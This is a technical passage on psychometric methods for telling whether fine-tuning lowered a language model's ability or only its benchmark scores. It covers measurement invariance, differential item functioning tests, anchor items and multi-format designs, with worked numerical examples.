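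Models tuned for a specialty scored 1.16 lower on general ability than the reference group, and models with no further training scored 1.19 lower. Because these gaps are nearly equal, the analysis gives little sign that specialty tuning reduces general ability. It also compares different models from different developers, so it can't show how tuning changed any one of them.

Whether an item counts as having shifted depends on how many abilities the statistical model includes. Suppose legal training improves a language model's answers to law questions and nothing else. In a factor model with only general ability, this appears as a rise in the intercepts of the law questions. If the factor model also includes legal knowledge as an ability, that ability has grown and the intercepts have stayed the same.

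The models' answers may not settle which abilities a benchmark measures. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used 134 models to study how many abilities its benchmarks measure and could not clearly decide between two and three. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives a case that more data would not resolve, because two related abilities can produce exactly the same correlations between items as one general ability plus two specific ones.

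### Reliability or validity

Researchers disagree about when a comparison between language models needs an invariance test. Sühr and colleagues argue that evaluators can't take invariance for granted even between two models, and give the example of fine-tuning a model on law. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A model that gained 10 percentage points on law and lost 50 on chemistry would answer about 25 more questions correctly, but it would be absurd to conclude that its general intelligence had risen.

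This is a strong argument against treating an MMLU average as a measure of general intelligence. It has less force when a developer tunes a model on law and tests it on arithmetic, because the training doesn't so obviously favor some test questions over others. The evaluator still has to check whether invariance holds in that case. Sühr and colleagues also accept benchmarks as a way to rank models, as long as nobody treats the scores as measurements of a trait.

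Lin, by contrast, treats comparisons across prompt variants or model versions as a matter of reliability, the consistency of a measurement. On this account, invariance tests are for comparing an underlying trait between groups, such as people and language models, or models with different architectures. But Lin is stricter in a note elsewhere in the paper, warning that score differences between models, versions or sets of prompts may need an invariance test before anyone interprets them as differences in the trait.

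Both positions make sense if the choice of test depends on the conclusion. An evaluator who wants to know how much a score moves when the prompt changes is asking about reliability. An evaluator who concludes that legal training damaged a model's arithmetic is making a claim about ability. Consistent scores can't support that claim, because a tuned model that never puts its answer where the harness reads it will get the same low score every time, whether or not it can do the arithmetic.

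The Stanford chapter calls such an influence construct-irrelevant variance and adds it to the factor model as a second cause:

Y = λθ + γN + z,

where Y is the score on an item, N is the nuisance, γ is the item's sensitivity to it, and z is whatever affects only that item. If fine-tuning changes N by ΔN, every affected item appears to shift by γΔN. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't average this out, because the nuisance affects them too.

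If evaluators can observe the nuisance, they can control it, for example by randomizing the position of the right answer when a model tends to choose option A. According to the Stanford chapter, a single benchmark can't separate a hidden nuisance from ability. In the worst case, γ is a fixed multiple k of λ for every item, so the total change is λ(Δθ + kΔN), which looks exactly like a loss of ability.

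More evidence has to come from outside the test. The Stanford chapter adopts the psychologist Denny Borsboom's definition, under which a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares this causal account with two others. A nomological network is a set of testable links between an ability, the ways of measuring it and the results it should predict. Under that approach, if legal training damaged a model's arithmetic, the model should also make errors in other tasks, perhaps bookkeeping or unit conversion.

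### What counts as a group

Human invariance studies compare groups that each contain many people. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues write in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* that psychologists also need invariance to compare experimental conditions or points in time. A model before and after fine-tuning resembles one person tested at two times. But one test-taker has only one ability at each time, so Var(η) is zero and the loading formula is undefined. The evaluator needs more test-takers, and Sühr and colleagues note that the field has not settled whether a model counts as an individual or a population.

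The closest match to a human study would give many models, say 50, the same legal training and compare the tuned versions with the originals. The models would differ in ability, so the evaluator could estimate loadings and intercepts before and after training. The results would describe the training's typical effect, but the developer's own model might be an exception. Verma's models, for example, differed widely in how much a template mismatch hurt their performance.

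Using models that are already public is cheaper, but the tuned and untuned groups may differ in ways other than tuning. In the analysis by Hardy and colleagues, the contributor category accounted for 8.6% of the variation in benchmark scores, architecture for 4.2%, and the type of training or deployment for 1.9%. The contributor category also captures differences in training data and documentation, so it doesn't isolate the developer's effect. Still, a gap between tuned and untuned models on a leaderboard may have little to do with tuning.

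Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, are another easy source of test-takers. But across checkpoints from a single run, ability and answer format may change together, so a factor model could register a change in format as a change in ability. A temporary collapse like the one Palit and colleagues observed would make this problem worse, because the checkpoints from that period would look less able.

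A seed is the starting number for a computer's random choices. Changing the seed while a model writes its answers produces many replies from the same weights, so all the variation between runs belongs to ε. A thousand runs would give a precise pass rate for each question but no information about its loading.

Changing the fine-tuning seed produces models with different weights, for instance because the examples come in a different order. Comparing these models can show whether a drop comes from the training recipe or from one unlucky run. But their abilities will probably be similar, which makes loadings hard to estimate. Producing a matching group of untuned models would also require repeating the original training.

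Prompt formats can also serve as groups. When the same models answer the same questions in two formats, their weights don't change, so the evaluator can assume that Δη is zero and attribute any difference to the items. Suppose the untuned model scores 70 with and without a chat template, while the tuned model scores 50 without it and 66 with it. The tuned model's deficit is 20 points without the template and 4 with it, so 16 points depend on the format. *Lifting the Benchmark Iceberg with Item-Response Theory* found that minor implementation details such as prompt format can change how models rank.

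The assumption fails if the formats require different abilities. The damaged models in Wang and Bagci's study could often choose an answer they could no longer write, so a gap between those two formats partly reflects a real difference in ability. Estimating loadings in each format also requires many models. Even so, Sühr and colleagues see this kind of experiment as an advantage over human testing, because researchers can change the order of the answer options, or train a model further on the test task, and observe the effect on that same model.

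### Related models and small pools

The standard methods assume that test-takers are independent, but language models often aren't. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few original models. Treating them as separate test-takers makes the estimates look too precise and biases the results toward the largest model families.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons*, gave a personality questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families, or about five per family. A standard formula for clustered samples estimates how many independent test-takers such a pool is worth:

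n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of models, m is the number per family, and ρ is the correlation between members of the same family. If ρ were 0.8, the 244 models would be worth about 58 independent ones. Families of unequal size would usually make the figure lower.

The relationship between a model and its own tuned version helps when the two are compared in pairs. It causes problems when an evaluator counts them as independent sources of information about the questions. Lin recommends averaging within clusters or using statistical models that account for them, with special corrections when there are few clusters.

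The questions may not be independent. Factor models assume that, among language models of equal ability, getting one question right doesn't change the chance of getting another right. Hardy and colleagues found pairs of questions that violated this assumption under every factor structure they tried. When they assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well. A good fit in both groups is therefore weak evidence even for configural invariance.

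A developer with only one pair of models can borrow item parameters from a large pool of models to estimate θ for each version. This is practical, but it assumes invariance instead of testing it, and it assumes that fine-tuning changes a model in the same way that models in the pool differ from one another. General ability in the leaderboard data rises steeply with model size, so the loadings largely describe how larger models differ from smaller ones. Legal training may damage arithmetic differently from how reducing the model's size would.

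Small pools of models make invariance tests weak. With 100 questions, the two-parameter model has 200 item parameters, and a full invariance test estimates them separately in each group. A few dozen models provide too little data for that many estimates, so an evaluator who finds no significant difference may have too few models to detect one. Ignoring which models belong to the same family causes the opposite error, because a quirk of one large family can look like an effect of tuning.

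Researchers who test people run into the same limit. *Health equity through health literacy*, a study of a 12-question survey in Finland, tested invariance between 379 native and 1,402 non-native speakers of English. For the Finnish version, it had 3,673 native speakers but only 39 migrants, so it examined the questions for differential item functioning instead, which requires fewer parameters. An evaluator with 39 language models would have to make the same choice, and those models would probably count as fewer than 39 independent test-takers.

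## Testing single questions for differential functioning

Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when test-takers from two groups have equal ability but different chances of passing the same question. If G is 0 for untuned models and 1 for tuned ones, a question shows DIF when

P(pass | θ, G = 1) ≠ P(pass | θ, G = 0)

at some level of the ability θ. This is a failure of measurement invariance in a single question. Testing each question separately tells an evaluator which ones to inspect.

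Groups can have different scores without any DIF. Suppose 200 untuned and 200 tuned models answer a question, and 40% of the weak models and 80% of the strong ones pass in both groups. If 50 of the untuned models are weak and 150 strong, 140 of them (70%) pass. If 150 of the tuned models are weak and 50 strong, 100 of them (50%) pass. The question works the same way in both groups despite the 20-point gap. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on developing tests of scientific concepts, uses real data to show that two groups' total scores can differ significantly even when no question is biased.

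### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The usual way to look for DIF is to sort test-takers into bands of similar ability and compare the groups within each band. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published the statistics for this comparison in 1959 for use in medicine. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) applied them to test questions.

Suppose a question asks for its answer in JSON. In this invented example, each ability band contains 100 untuned and 100 tuned models.

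| Ability band | Untuned, pass | Untuned, fail | Tuned, pass | Tuned, fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

Overall, 60% of the untuned models and 40% of the tuned models pass. The gap is again 20 points, but this time it also appears within each band.

The evaluator first compares the odds of passing. In the low band they are 40 to 60 for untuned models and 20 to 80 for tuned ones, so the untuned models' odds are 2.67 times as high. The ratio in the high band is also 2.67. To combine the bands, let U₊ and U₋ be the numbers of untuned models that pass and fail, T₊ and T₋ the same for tuned models, and N the number of models in the band. The common odds ratio is

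α = Σ(U₊ · T₋ / N) / Σ(U₋ · T₊ / N),

which here comes to

(40 × 80/200 + 80 × 40/200) / (60 × 20/200 + 20 × 60/200) = 32/12 ≈ 2.67.

A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF, and a ratio above 1 means that the question favors the untuned models.

The next step is to test whether chance could explain the difference. If tuning had no effect, untuned models should account for half of the passes in each band, or 30 in the low band and 70 in the high one. They account for 40 and 80, a total of 20 more than expected. The test subtracts a correction of 0.5 from this excess, squares the result and divides it by the variance, 21.1, which gives 18.0. If the models were independent, chance would produce a value at least this large about twice in 100,000 tries.

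The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organization, puts the odds ratio on a scale of its own:

Δ = −2.35 ln α.

For the JSON question, Δ is −2.35 × 0.98, or about −2.3. A negative value means the question is harder for the tuned models than their ability would suggest. Testers then sort questions into three classes by the absolute value of Δ. The last column of the table shows what each class means for a question with a 50% pass rate among the untuned models in a band.

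| Class | Size of Δ | Odds ratio | Tuned models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 1 | Below 1.53 | More than 40% |
| B, moderate | 1 to 1.5 | 1.53 to 1.89 | 35 to 40% |
| C, large | 1.5 or more | 1.89 or more | 35% or less |

The JSON question falls well inside class C. Testers use the classes alongside the significance test because, with enough test-takers, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. But the classes are based on odds ratios, so a question in class C can contribute very little to a drop in the total score. For example, if 98% of untuned models pass an easy question, an odds ratio of 1.89 lowers the tuned models' pass rate only to about 96%.

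The test depends on how closely the models are matched in ability. With two wide bands, the tuned models might mostly fall near the bottom of each band, and an ordinary difference in ability would then look like DIF. Narrower bands reduce this problem but leave fewer models in each.

Matching on the total score can also mislead. Holland and Thayer showed that it works when all questions discriminate equally well between strong and weak test-takers and the total includes the question under test. Zwick (1989) points out in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* that this result doesn't extend to questions in general. A question can therefore fail the Mantel-Haenszel test even when its pass rate depends on ability in the same way in both groups.

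### DIF that changes with ability

The JSON question shows uniform DIF because it puts tuned models at a disadvantage at every ability level. In non-uniform DIF, the group with the advantage depends on the ability level.

Suppose instead that tuning taught weak models to write valid JSON but led strong ones to surround it with explanations that the harness can't parse. In the low band, 60 of the 100 tuned models pass, compared with 40 of the 100 untuned ones. In the high band, 60 tuned models pass, compared with 80 untuned ones. The Mantel-Haenszel sums are 8 + 16 and 18 + 6, so α is 24/24 = 1. The test detects no difference between the groups, although their pass rates differ by 20 points in both bands.

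Logistic regression can detect both kinds. The evaluator fits

logit P = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

to the answers to one question. The coefficient β₂ measures a shift that applies at every ability level, and β₃ measures how the shift changes with ability. (They correspond to changes in difficulty and discrimination in the two-parameter model.) To test for uniform DIF, the evaluator leaves out the β₃ term and checks whether adding β₂ improves the fit by more than chance would. To test for non-uniform DIF, the evaluator checks whether adding β₃ improves it further.

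If θ is 0 in the low band and 1 in the high band, the original JSON example gives β₂ = −0.98 and β₃ = 0. Multiplying β₂ by 2.35 gives −2.3, the same as the Mantel-Haenszel result. The second example gives β₂ = 0.81 and β₃ = −1.79. Since β₁ is 1.79, β₁ and β₃ cancel for tuned models. These models pass 60% of the time in both bands, so the question no longer measures their ability.

Logistic regression also uses each model's estimated ability without cutting it into bands, but testers disagree about how to judge the size of its results. One common measure is how much the group terms raise R², a score for how well the regression predicts the answers. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) lists two published sets of cutoffs, and a rise of 0.10 is negligible under one and large under the other. In the paper's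 simulations, some common measures classified the same DIF inconsistently or understated it, so an evaluator should report which measure and cutoffs produced a flag.

### What a flag leaves open

A DIF flag doesn't show why a question behaves differently. Any of three problems could produce the counts in the table. The tuned models might write correct JSON but put it inside a sentence, which makes the harness reject the answer. They might have lost the ability to write JSON. Or they might misunderstand this particular question because its wording resembles something in the legal training data.

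The cause of DIF determines what to do about the question. *Differential Item Functioning*, an online tutorial, calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for bias. Cichrová and colleagues explain that DIF means the question also depends on a second trait, and that it may be reasonable to keep the question if that trait is part of what the test should measure. For example, a test of arithmetic shouldn't depend on the ability to write JSON, but a test for a model that has to send commands to other software should measure it.

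Reading the questions may not reveal the cause of DIF. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for DIF among five families of models on five benchmarks. They split the models into two halves with no developers in common and analyzed each half separately. The effects were partly repeatable. Of the 20% of questions with the most DIF in one half, 31.5% to 38.5% were also in the top 20% in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance.

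They then took 50 of these repeatable questions from each benchmark and paired each with a similar question that showed less DIF. Two language models labelled the content of all 500 questions without being told which set each came from. None of ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a question involved space or time, reliably distinguished the two sets. Human experts might have found a difference that the models missed, but the result is a reason not to invent an explanation for a flag after seeing it.

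To measure how much of the effect is due to format, it is better to examine the replies than the questions. An evaluator can score the content and template of the replies separately, as Wang and Bagci did, and then repeat the DIF test on the content score.

Zheng and Yang also tested how much DIF affected rankings by rescoring the models on the half of the questions with the least DIF. On four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that had scored within one point of each other changed places. That was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with random sets of the same number of questions. But among all pairs from different families, only 2.5% to 4.2% changed places. DIF of this kind could easily explain a one-point drop after fine-tuning, but would rarely explain a 20-point drop. It might explain a larger drop if fine-tuning shifted many questions in the same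 direction, which differences between families did not seem to do.

### Model families on MMLU

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) is the largest of three recent audits and covers all 14,042 MMLU questions. Paquin and Jain used answers from 1,000 open models, which they sorted into ten ability bands. They then used the Mantel-Haenszel test to compare each of three other model families with 319 Llama models. The share of questions in class B or C was 42.9% for Mixtral, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi.

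These shares are high, but probably partly by chance. If a family has 50 models and half of the models in each group pass a question, Δ has a standard error of about 0.7. Roughly one question in six would then reach class B or C on the size of Δ alone, without any real DIF. Related models make the estimates noisier. Paquin and Jain found only 869 distinct models among the 1,000, built from 50 combinations of family and size.

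Questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics showed DIF more often than other questions, by 7.2 to 7.5 percentage points in each family. The excess remained when the researchers repeated the matching with only the 4,714 questions that had been in class A for every family. One possible reason is that 78% of MMLU covers other subjects, so two models with the same overall ability can differ in science. If a family is strong in science relative to its overall ability, the science questions will appear too easy for it. The remedy would be to match models on a narrower ability, which the next audit tried.

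### Developers on HarmBench

HarmBench is a set of prompts that ask for harmful content, and a model passes by refusing. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 of the prompts. They estimated each model's general tendency to refuse, sorted the models into three bands and ran the Mantel-Haenszel test on every prompt.

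Testing hundreds of prompts produces false alarms. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when only about 5% of a test's questions are flagged, many of those flags may be errors. Stewart and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 sets of answers with no DIF and recorded the most extreme result in each. They flagged a real prompt only if its result exceeded 95% of those extremes, which 13 prompts did. Logistic regression, with a cutoff set the same way, flagged 17.

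HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests set inside a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material. When the researchers estimated a separate refusal score for each type and matched models on those scores, the 13 flags fell to 1 and the 17 flags fell to 2. This suggests that most of the DIF came from treating three tendencies as one. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric, for example, depends partly on whether it memorized the lyric.

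Stewart and colleagues caution that the fall doesn't rule out real differences between the developers. The narrower scores are calculated from the same prompts that are being tested, so matching on them can hide a difference. If one developer had trained its models especially hard to refuse copyright requests, the copyright prompts would show DIF when models were matched on the overall score. If they were matched on the copyright score, that developer's models would count as better at refusing such requests, and the flags would disappear. An evaluator who matched tuned and untuned models on a score made up of JSON questions would have the same problem.

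The strict cutoff also makes the fall look more complete than it was. With a looser cutoff, set separately for each prompt, the Mantel-Haenszel flags fell from 94 to 50 across the three types, and chance alone would produce about 20. A lack of flags is weak evidence in such a small sample, since a typical band contains only three or four Anthropic models when there are three bands.

The audit includes a clear case of unequal scores with little sign of DIF. Models available only through their developers' services passed 77.6% of the prompts on average, while openly released models passed 50.7%. After the researchers matched the two groups on ability, no prompt reached the strict cutoff.

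### The same models in different languages

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave the same models the same questions in translation, so the groups being compared were languages. They tested 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 MMLU questions in seven languages.

Because a model may be less able in Swahili than in English, the researchers used a different method from Mantel-Haenszel. They estimated the difficulty of every question in each language. To put the languages on one scale, they used as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages. They then tested whether each remaining question's difficulty still differed from its difficulty in English.

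On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM problems showed DIF, with a range of 34% to 63% across languages. The average shift was 1.14 logits, enough to lower a pass rate of 50% to 24% or raise it to 76%. On MMLU, an average of 31.8% of the tested questions showed DIF, from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili, and the average shift was 1.50 logits.

These rates leave out the anchors, which the researchers chose for their stability. If none of the anchors has DIF, the MGSM figure is about 36% of all 250 problems. The flags also don't distinguish poor translations from gaps in the models' knowledge of the language. Still, each model answered both versions, so differences between two sets of models can't explain the shifts. Comparing a model with its own tuned version would have the same advantage.

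### Comparing models with their own tuned versions

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used DIF analysis to compare untuned models with their tuned versions. Researchers have used it to compare model families, developers and languages, and Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues used it to compare people with chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*.

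The closest study is *SkillEval* (2026), which compared 81 untuned models with their instruction-tuned versions on 100 skills. Estimated mastery was more than 0.01 higher in the tuned versions on 38 skills and more than 0.01 lower on 36. The largest average gain, 0.126, was on the skills measured mainly by IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. The study compares skills rather than single questions, and it assumes that the questions work the same way in both versions.

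A DIF study would need many such pairs. If half of the untuned models at a given ability level pass a question, detecting an effect at the border of class C four times out of five would take about 160 independent models in each group. Testing 100 questions, with a standard correction for false alarms, would take nearly 400 per group. Models from the same family would add less information than independent ones, so the study should include many families. It should also give every model the same fine-tuning. Both versions of each model would have to answer the same prompts in the same harness, and the researchers would have to save every reply.

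The study would also need an ability estimate that doesn't depend on the suspect questions. To compare older and newer AI agents on hard tasks, *CurveShift* (2026) estimated each agent's ability without those tasks, held that estimate fixed, then measured whether newer agents did better on the hard tasks than that estimate predicted. A study of fine-tuning could estimate ability from plain questions whose replies people had checked, then test the JSON questions.

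The ordinary Mantel-Haenszel test treats the two groups as unrelated, so it ignores the pairing between them. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) used paired tests to compare models' responses in Chinese and English, counting the cases where a model gave a valid answer in only one language. The paper doesn't treat the results as conventional DIF because the tests don't adjust for an underlying trait. With tuned models, such a count would not distinguish a general loss of ability from a problem with one question.

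The trusted questions can supply the adjustment. For each question, let L be the number of pairs in which only the untuned version passes and W the number in which only the tuned version does. If all questions discriminate equally well and tuning costs every model about the same amount of ability, then

ln(L/W) ≈ δ + d,

where δ is the general loss of ability and d is the extra shift in that question. The question's difficulty cancels out because both versions face the same question.

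Suppose there are 200 pairs. On a typical trusted question, 30 models lose the right answer after tuning and 20 gain it, a ratio of 1.5. On the JSON question, 40 lose it and 10 gain it, a ratio of 4. Dividing 4 by 1.5 gives an odds ratio of 2.67 for the JSON question alone, the same as in the first example. If the researchers know the ratio of 1.5 precisely, the logarithm of this odds ratio is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. That is convincing if they singled out the question in advance, but not if they picked it as the most extreme of 100.

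The researchers should then check whether the flags reappear in model families they left out of the first analysis. To learn the cause, they could tune a second copy of each model on the same legal material with some JSON examples mixed in. If the flags disappear, the original training probably disrupted the models' output format, although the JSON examples might also have taught them something new.

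A developer with only one pair of models can't run such a study, but could take a list of suspect questions from a larger study that used similar training and read the tuned model's replies to those questions first.

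## Why item tests alone cannot settle a uniform drop

A DIF test finds questions that have become harder relative to the others. If fine-tuning makes every question harder by the same amount, the test flags none of them, and the answers look exactly as they would if the model had lost ability. A larger study would not help, because both explanations predict the same data.

### Two explanations, one set of answers

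Recall the two-parameter model, with ability θ, difficulty b and discrimination a:

logit P = a(θ − b).

Suppose fine-tuning lowers the model's ability θ by δ. The logit becomes a((θ − δ) − b). Now suppose instead that ability stays the same, but the tuned model handles the test's format badly, which raises every question's difficulty b by δ. The logit becomes a(θ − (b + δ)). Both expressions equal a(θ − b − δ), so each question's pass rate is the same in both cases.

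The table shows this for three questions when θ starts at 1 and δ is 1.

| Question | a | b | Untuned pass rate | Tuned pass rate if θ falls to 0 | Tuned pass rate if every b rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 27% |

The formula treats answers to different questions as independent once the ability is fixed. So if every question has the same pass rate under both explanations, every complete pattern of answers also has the same probability under both. Any statistic an evaluator calculates from the answers, such as a factor loading or an odds ratio, will then have the same distribution under both. More attempts would give more precise estimates of the pass rates, but those rates would still fit both explanations.

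*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows that when two large groups answer at least three questions, each of which discriminates equally well in both groups, the only thing the answers cannot determine is a shift common to all the questions. Because of this ambiguity, *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* (Bechger and Maris, 2015) defines differential item functioning (DIF) for pairs of questions. The answers can show that a JSON question has become one logit harder relative to a plain question, but not whether the JSON question became harder or the plain one easier.

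Some elicitation failures affect the whole test but still leave a recognizable pattern in the item scores. If the harness fails to read 30% of the tuned model's replies, regardless of the question, a pass rate of 50% falls to 35% and one of 98% falls to 69%. A loss of ability that lowered 50% to 35% would lower 98% only to about 96% on an equally discriminating question. Large losses on very easy questions are therefore a reason to suspect the harness, but they don't prove it is at fault, because a model that refuses or stops mid-reply at random would produce the same scores.

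### Anchor items

An evaluator can decide between lower ability and harder questions by assuming that one question, the anchor item, is as difficult for the tuned model as it was for the untuned one. If the anchor is question 1 in the table, the fall from 88% to 73% on it must come from lower ability. That sets the loss of ability at 1, and the evaluator can measure every other question against it.

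Even methods without an explicit anchor rely on one. A Mantel-Haenszel test that matches models on total score uses the full set of questions as its anchor. If fine-tuning has made every question harder by the same amount, the test matches tuned models with less able untuned ones and flags no questions.

A wrong anchor gives wrong results without any warning. *Differential Item Functioning*, a November 2026 review by Gabriel Wallin and Qi Huang, gives an example with five questions. The first three work the same way in both groups, while the fourth and fifth are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If an analyst chooses the fifth as the anchor, the second group appears 0.8 logits more able than it is. The fifth question then seems fair and the first three seem biased against the second group by 0.8 logits each. This account fits the data exactly as well as the true one.

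Analysts who don't know which questions to trust often use purification. They start with a provisional set of anchors, often the whole test, and check every question against it. They drop the flagged questions from the set, re-estimate ability from the rest, and repeat until the set stops changing. The procedure is circular because the current anchors define the scale for judging the questions, and those judgments determine the next anchors. Wallin and Huang point out that a stable final set may still contain unfair questions.

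Suppose fine-tuning leaves a model's ability intact but makes 60 JSON questions harder by 0.85 logits, enough to lower a pass rate from 70% to 50%, while 40 plain questions stay as hard as before. If all 100 questions serve as the first anchor, the average shift of 0.51 logits looks like a loss of ability. Relative to that average, the JSON questions seem 0.34 logits too hard and the plain ones 0.51 too easy. Purification tends to drop the plain questions first because their apparent shift is larger. It could end with only JSON questions as anchors, and the model would then appear to have lost 0.85 logits of ability while the 40 plain questions became easier.

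Statisticians have developed alternatives to purification, but these also need an assumption about the questions. Chen and colleagues choose the common shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF effects. Unlike purification, their method gives valid error bars. When all questions discriminate equally well, it is sure to find the right shift if more than half of them are free of DIF. That assumption is often reasonable for a school exam, where experts have reviewed each question and expect only a few bad ones. It is much less reasonable after fine-tuning, when a single new behavior can affect most of a test. In the JSON example, the method would make the same mistake as purification.

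Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, warn that an analyst with real data cannot check whether the choice of anchors worked. They slide one group's question difficulties past the other's and, at each position, calculate how unequally the differences are spread over the questions, using the Gini index, which economists use to measure wealth inequality. A high value means that a few questions account for most of the DIF. In the JSON example, the index would peak at 0.6 where the JSON questions line up and at 0.4 where the plain ones do. An evaluator who chose the higher peak would get the wrong answer, but would at least see from the second that another explanation exists.

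An evaluator can read the replies and also use a recovery test to check whether the model can still answer the anchor questions. Wallin and Huang recommend reporting how much the conclusion changes under different plausible anchors. They list differential item functioning (DIF) that is widespread or mostly in one direction as an unsolved problem for methods without anchors, and fine-tuning could easily cause both.

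### The same questions in several formats

A crossed design gives both models the same questions in several formats. This still requires an assumption, but it can make one explanation much more plausible than the others.

Suppose an evaluator turns 1,000 questions into multiple-choice, short-answer and JSON versions. The untuned model scores 80%, 75% and 74%. The table shows three possible results for the tuned model, with the change in logits in brackets.

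| Result | Multiple choice | Short answer | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format problem | 79% (−0.06) | 73% (−0.10) | 31% (−1.85) |
| Common drop | 60% (−0.98) | 52% (−1.02) | 50% (−1.05) |
| Ambiguous | 79% (−0.06) | 50% (−1.10) | 48% (−1.13) |

If each format's score behaves like a single question with a discrimination of 1, the change in format f is

change in logit = −(δ + h_f),

where δ is the loss of ability and h_f is the extra handicap in that format. The formula assumes that the two effects simply add up, as task and format effects nearly did in Wang and Bagci's damaged models. It gives three equations with four unknowns: δ and one handicap for each format. The evaluator still has to assume something about at least one of them.

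The simplest assumption for the first result is that the multiple-choice handicap is zero. Since the questions are the same, almost all of the fall in JSON must then come from the format. Fine-tuning could instead have lowered the ability by 1.85 and made the other two formats easier by nearly the same amount. That would be an unlikely coincidence, although training on multiple-choice and short-answer questions could make those formats somewhat easier. As with a DIF flag, the evaluator has to read the replies to find out what went wrong with the JSON.

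In the second result, the model's scores fell by about one logit in every format. (Correcting for guessing changes the multiple-choice drop from −0.98 to −1.15, still close to the others.) The simplest explanation is a loss of ability, because three unrelated format failures would probably not be the same size, but a single fault could also affect all three formats. Wrapping every question in the wrong chat template for the tuned model would lower all the scores, and an unsuitable system prompt or a new tendency to refuse could do the same.

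The evaluator can also vary the suspected cause. Testing each of the three formats with two templates gives six conditions per model. If the right template raises the tuned model's scores to 78%, 74% and 73%, the wrong template caused most of the drop. If the scores stay low, the evaluator has ruled out only the template as the cause. Any fault that is the same in all six conditions still looks like a loss of ability.

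It helps to choose formats that share as little as possible. Short answers and JSON both require the model to write, so a low token limit or a faulty parser could lower both scores. Comparing the probabilities of listed answers avoids both problems, so a drop there too would rule out more explanations. But all three formats still use the same questions and weights, and some elicitation failures lie in the weights. When Zheng and colleagues' model stopped recalling facts about invented people, brief training on facts about other people restored nearly all of the lost recall. A change like that could lower the scores in every format without erasing any knowledge.

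In the third result, the tuned model can still choose the right answer but often fails to write it. It may have lost recall, so that it recognizes the answer in a list but can't retrieve it without one. Or the loss may be in production, where the model retrieves the answer but doesn't put it into a reply that the harness accepts. A model can also eliminate bad options on multiple-choice questions, so a good score doesn't prove that it knows the answer.

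Two further tests can narrow down the cause. The evaluator can put the right answer in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it as a short answer or in JSON. If it does so 98% of the time, neither the formats nor the parser can explain a 25-point drop. The evaluator can also leave the options out of the prompt and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option's text. If the right answer usually ranks first, the failure probably occurs when the model writes its reply. If it doesn't, the model has probably lost the ability to recall the fact, though the fact may still be stored in a form this test doesn't detect.

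### Several abilities, several methods

Psychologists have used crossed designs for decades to separate the effect of the trait being measured from the effect of the method used to measure it. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and arranging all the correlations in one table. For example, a study of schoolchildren might measure both shyness and diligence through ratings by parents, teachers and classmates.

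The table allows two checks. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree, which is convergent validity. Measures of different traits should agree much less, even when they use the same method, which is discriminant validity. If teachers' ratings of shyness match their ratings of diligence better than they match parents' ratings of shyness, the scores reflect the teachers more than they reflect shyness. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains that the main diagonal holds each measure's reliability, which should be among the highest values in the table.

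For language models, the formats are the methods and the abilities are the traits. Suppose a researcher gives many models the same fine-tuning and records how much each model's scores change. If the change in JSON arithmetic scores correlates at 0.8 with the change in JSON history scores, but only at 0.2 with the change in multiple-choice arithmetic scores, the changes in JSON scores mainly reflect changes in how well the models handle JSON.

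A developer with one pair of models can't calculate these correlations but can still use the idea. The three-format example has several methods but only one trait, so it shows only whether the methods agree. Suppose the questions whose scores fell in all three formats were all arithmetic, and the evaluator adds geography questions of similar length and difficulty. If the geography scores stay near 80%, 75% and 74% under the same template and harness, a template fault is unlikely to explain the arithmetic scores. If geography also falls by one logit in every format, a shared fault becomes more likely, although general damage to the model would produce the same result.

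The ability used for comparison has to be as sensitive to the suspected fault as arithmetic is. A low token limit, for example, would hardly affect questions about capital cities but could cut long calculations short. Even a good comparison shows only that the problem is specific to arithmetic. A model that had switched to a worse style of mathematical reasoning would give the same result as one that had lost the ability to calculate.

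### Surprising patterns of answers

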